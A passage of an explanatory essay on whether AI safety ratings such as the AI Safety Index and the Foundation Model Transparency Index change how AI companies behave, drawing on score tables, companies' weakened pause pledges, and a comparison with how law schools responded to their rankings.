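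Other official attention has mattered less. The United Nations University repeated the findings of the first AI Safety Index on its blog, but a university blog post doesn't bind any government. In March 2026 the institute that publishes the index announced that Florida's governor had told state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI. Florida evidently trusts the institute, but the partnership had nothing to do with its grades.

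Governments may also need information that a company grade can't provide. The Future of Life Institute notes that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic had the highest grade in the Index at the time. The department was deciding about one model, so an average across six areas of company policy would have been little help.

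eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that business buyers treat the Index as a guide to how well a supplier governs itself, not as a ranking of products. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that buyers use the Index this way. Buyers, investors and insurers rarely publish the reasons for their decisions, so some may be using ratings without outsiders knowing.

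### Why scores rise and fall

Six companies have appeared in every edition of the AI Safety Index. Their average score rose by about 0.5 points in the first year and then fell slightly.

| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
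| xAI | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The rise doesn't show that the Index made companies safer, because the law may have influenced them more. All six companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write safety frameworks, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the first edition. Meta has since published one, and its grade for frameworks has risen from an F to a C-. The institute itself says that companies published and updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

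The Index's criteria also changed, from 42 indicators to 35 and then 37. It dropped some, such as carbon offsets, and added others, such as military use. A company can also raise its score by disclosing more. If it shows the institute a good whistleblower policy it already had, its grade may improve although its staff are no better protected.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers stronger evidence of influence, at least over disclosure. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 on the same 100 indicators. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies for reports instead of relying on public information, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. Others earned points more easily, by clarifying that they had not used human workers to create training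 data.

The average fell back to 41 in 2025, but most of the indicators had changed. Meta lost 29 points, about half its score, between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but its AI Safety Index score rose from 0.65 to 1.10 in the year to December 2025. A company can evidently do more of what one assessor rewards while disclosing less to another.

The best example of ratings influencing companies concerns what they disclose about protecting their AI models from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that promised the Biden administration to protect their models had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say the Index prompted some of those disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure how much disclosure increased.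 Companies may also have described their protections without strengthening them.

Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies mainly want to avoid a very low rank. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of their 2025 ranking. If they are right, a scorecard can push the worst performers to improve but gives the others little reason to go further.

### Cheap advice and costly advice

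The institute gives each company recommendations as well as grades, so its December 2025 advice provides a simple test of its influence.

| Advice in December 2025 | Companies advised | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the survey | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Meta did; the other two did not |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None had; the institute repeated the advice |
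| Publish a whistleblower policy | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | The institute repeated the advice |
| Make danger thresholds measurable | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The institute repeated the advice |
| Lobby less against state AI laws | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The institute told both to align their policy positions with their safety commitments |

Seven months is a short time to rewrite a safety framework, and companies may have made progress that the institute didn't credit. Still, the one item in the table that a company clearly adopted required the fewest resources. Companies can also drop more demanding practices. In 2024 reviewers praised OpenAI's uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that none of the nine companies was running such trials by July 2026.

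Four leading companies weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development, potentially their most demanding commitments, while the institute was grading them. Sabina Nong, who led evidence gathering for the Index, explained the changes to Krishan. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds without adequate safeguards, but now it will consider pausing only if its competitors do the same. OpenAI added similar conditions, and Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their pledges.

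Grades for safety frameworks didn't consistently fall when companies abandoned pledges. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade rose from a C+ to a B- and Meta's from a D+ to a C-, while OpenAI's stayed at a C+ and Google DeepMind's fell to a C. The frameworks had become more detailed in other ways, and the panel had changed. But a company has little reason to keep a pledge if it expects extra detail to raise its grade more than abandoning the pledge lowers it.

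The Index helped publicise the retreat, which Axios put in its headline. The companies might have retreated further without that attention, but this can't be checked. Tegmark says they retreated because they feel trapped in a race and fear that competitors will overtake any company that stops. Being overtaken would hurt a company much more than a lower grade.

### What law schools did about their rankings

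Law schools show what can happen when a ranking has much more influence than AI safety ratings do. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, administrators and professors about how American law schools responded to the annual U.S. News & World Report rankings. Many interviewees thought the rankings measured schools poorly but could not ignore them because applicants and employers paid attention.

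Espeland and Sauder found that schools moved money towards whatever the rankings counted, such as scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Staff jobs also changed; careers offices, for example, had to spend more time tracking down graduates to record whether they had work. Some schools gamed the figures by admitting applicants with lower scores as part-time students, whose results didn't count, or by temporarily hiring their own unemployed graduates.

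The rankings could also be self-fulfilling. Part of each school's rank came from a survey of its reputation among academics and lawyers, who knew little about most schools and whose answers earlier rankings could influence. Ranking schools on a single scale also made small differences look important, and a school could lose good applicants after a slight drop.

Some of this has already happened in AI. Companies set up internal processes to prepare their reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so the measure has changed how at least some staff spend their time. The AI Safety Index turns tiny differences into different letter grades, and Mistral's complaint about the index's method resembles the objections of law schools that didn't fit a common scale.

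There is less evidence of gaming. Under the older transparency indicators, a company could earn a point with a description of its model's abilities as vague as "text generation", which is one reason the team made them stricter. The new rules have their own weakness, because a company can earn a point by saying that it lacks some information and naming who has it. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 100% for transparency about usage data, although no company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Anthropic, which had published an analysis of a million conversations, scored 60%. Writer followed the rules, but outsiders learn less from its disclosures than they might expect from a perfect score.

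Nobody has shown that AI safety ratings are self-fulfilling. A company's last grade may influence AI Safety Index reviewers when they choose the next one, but outsiders can't test this without seeing each reviewer's grades. Large customers could have a stronger effect by refusing to buy from companies with low grades. Those companies would earn less and have less to spend on safety, but they would have a much stronger reason to improve or to game the measure.
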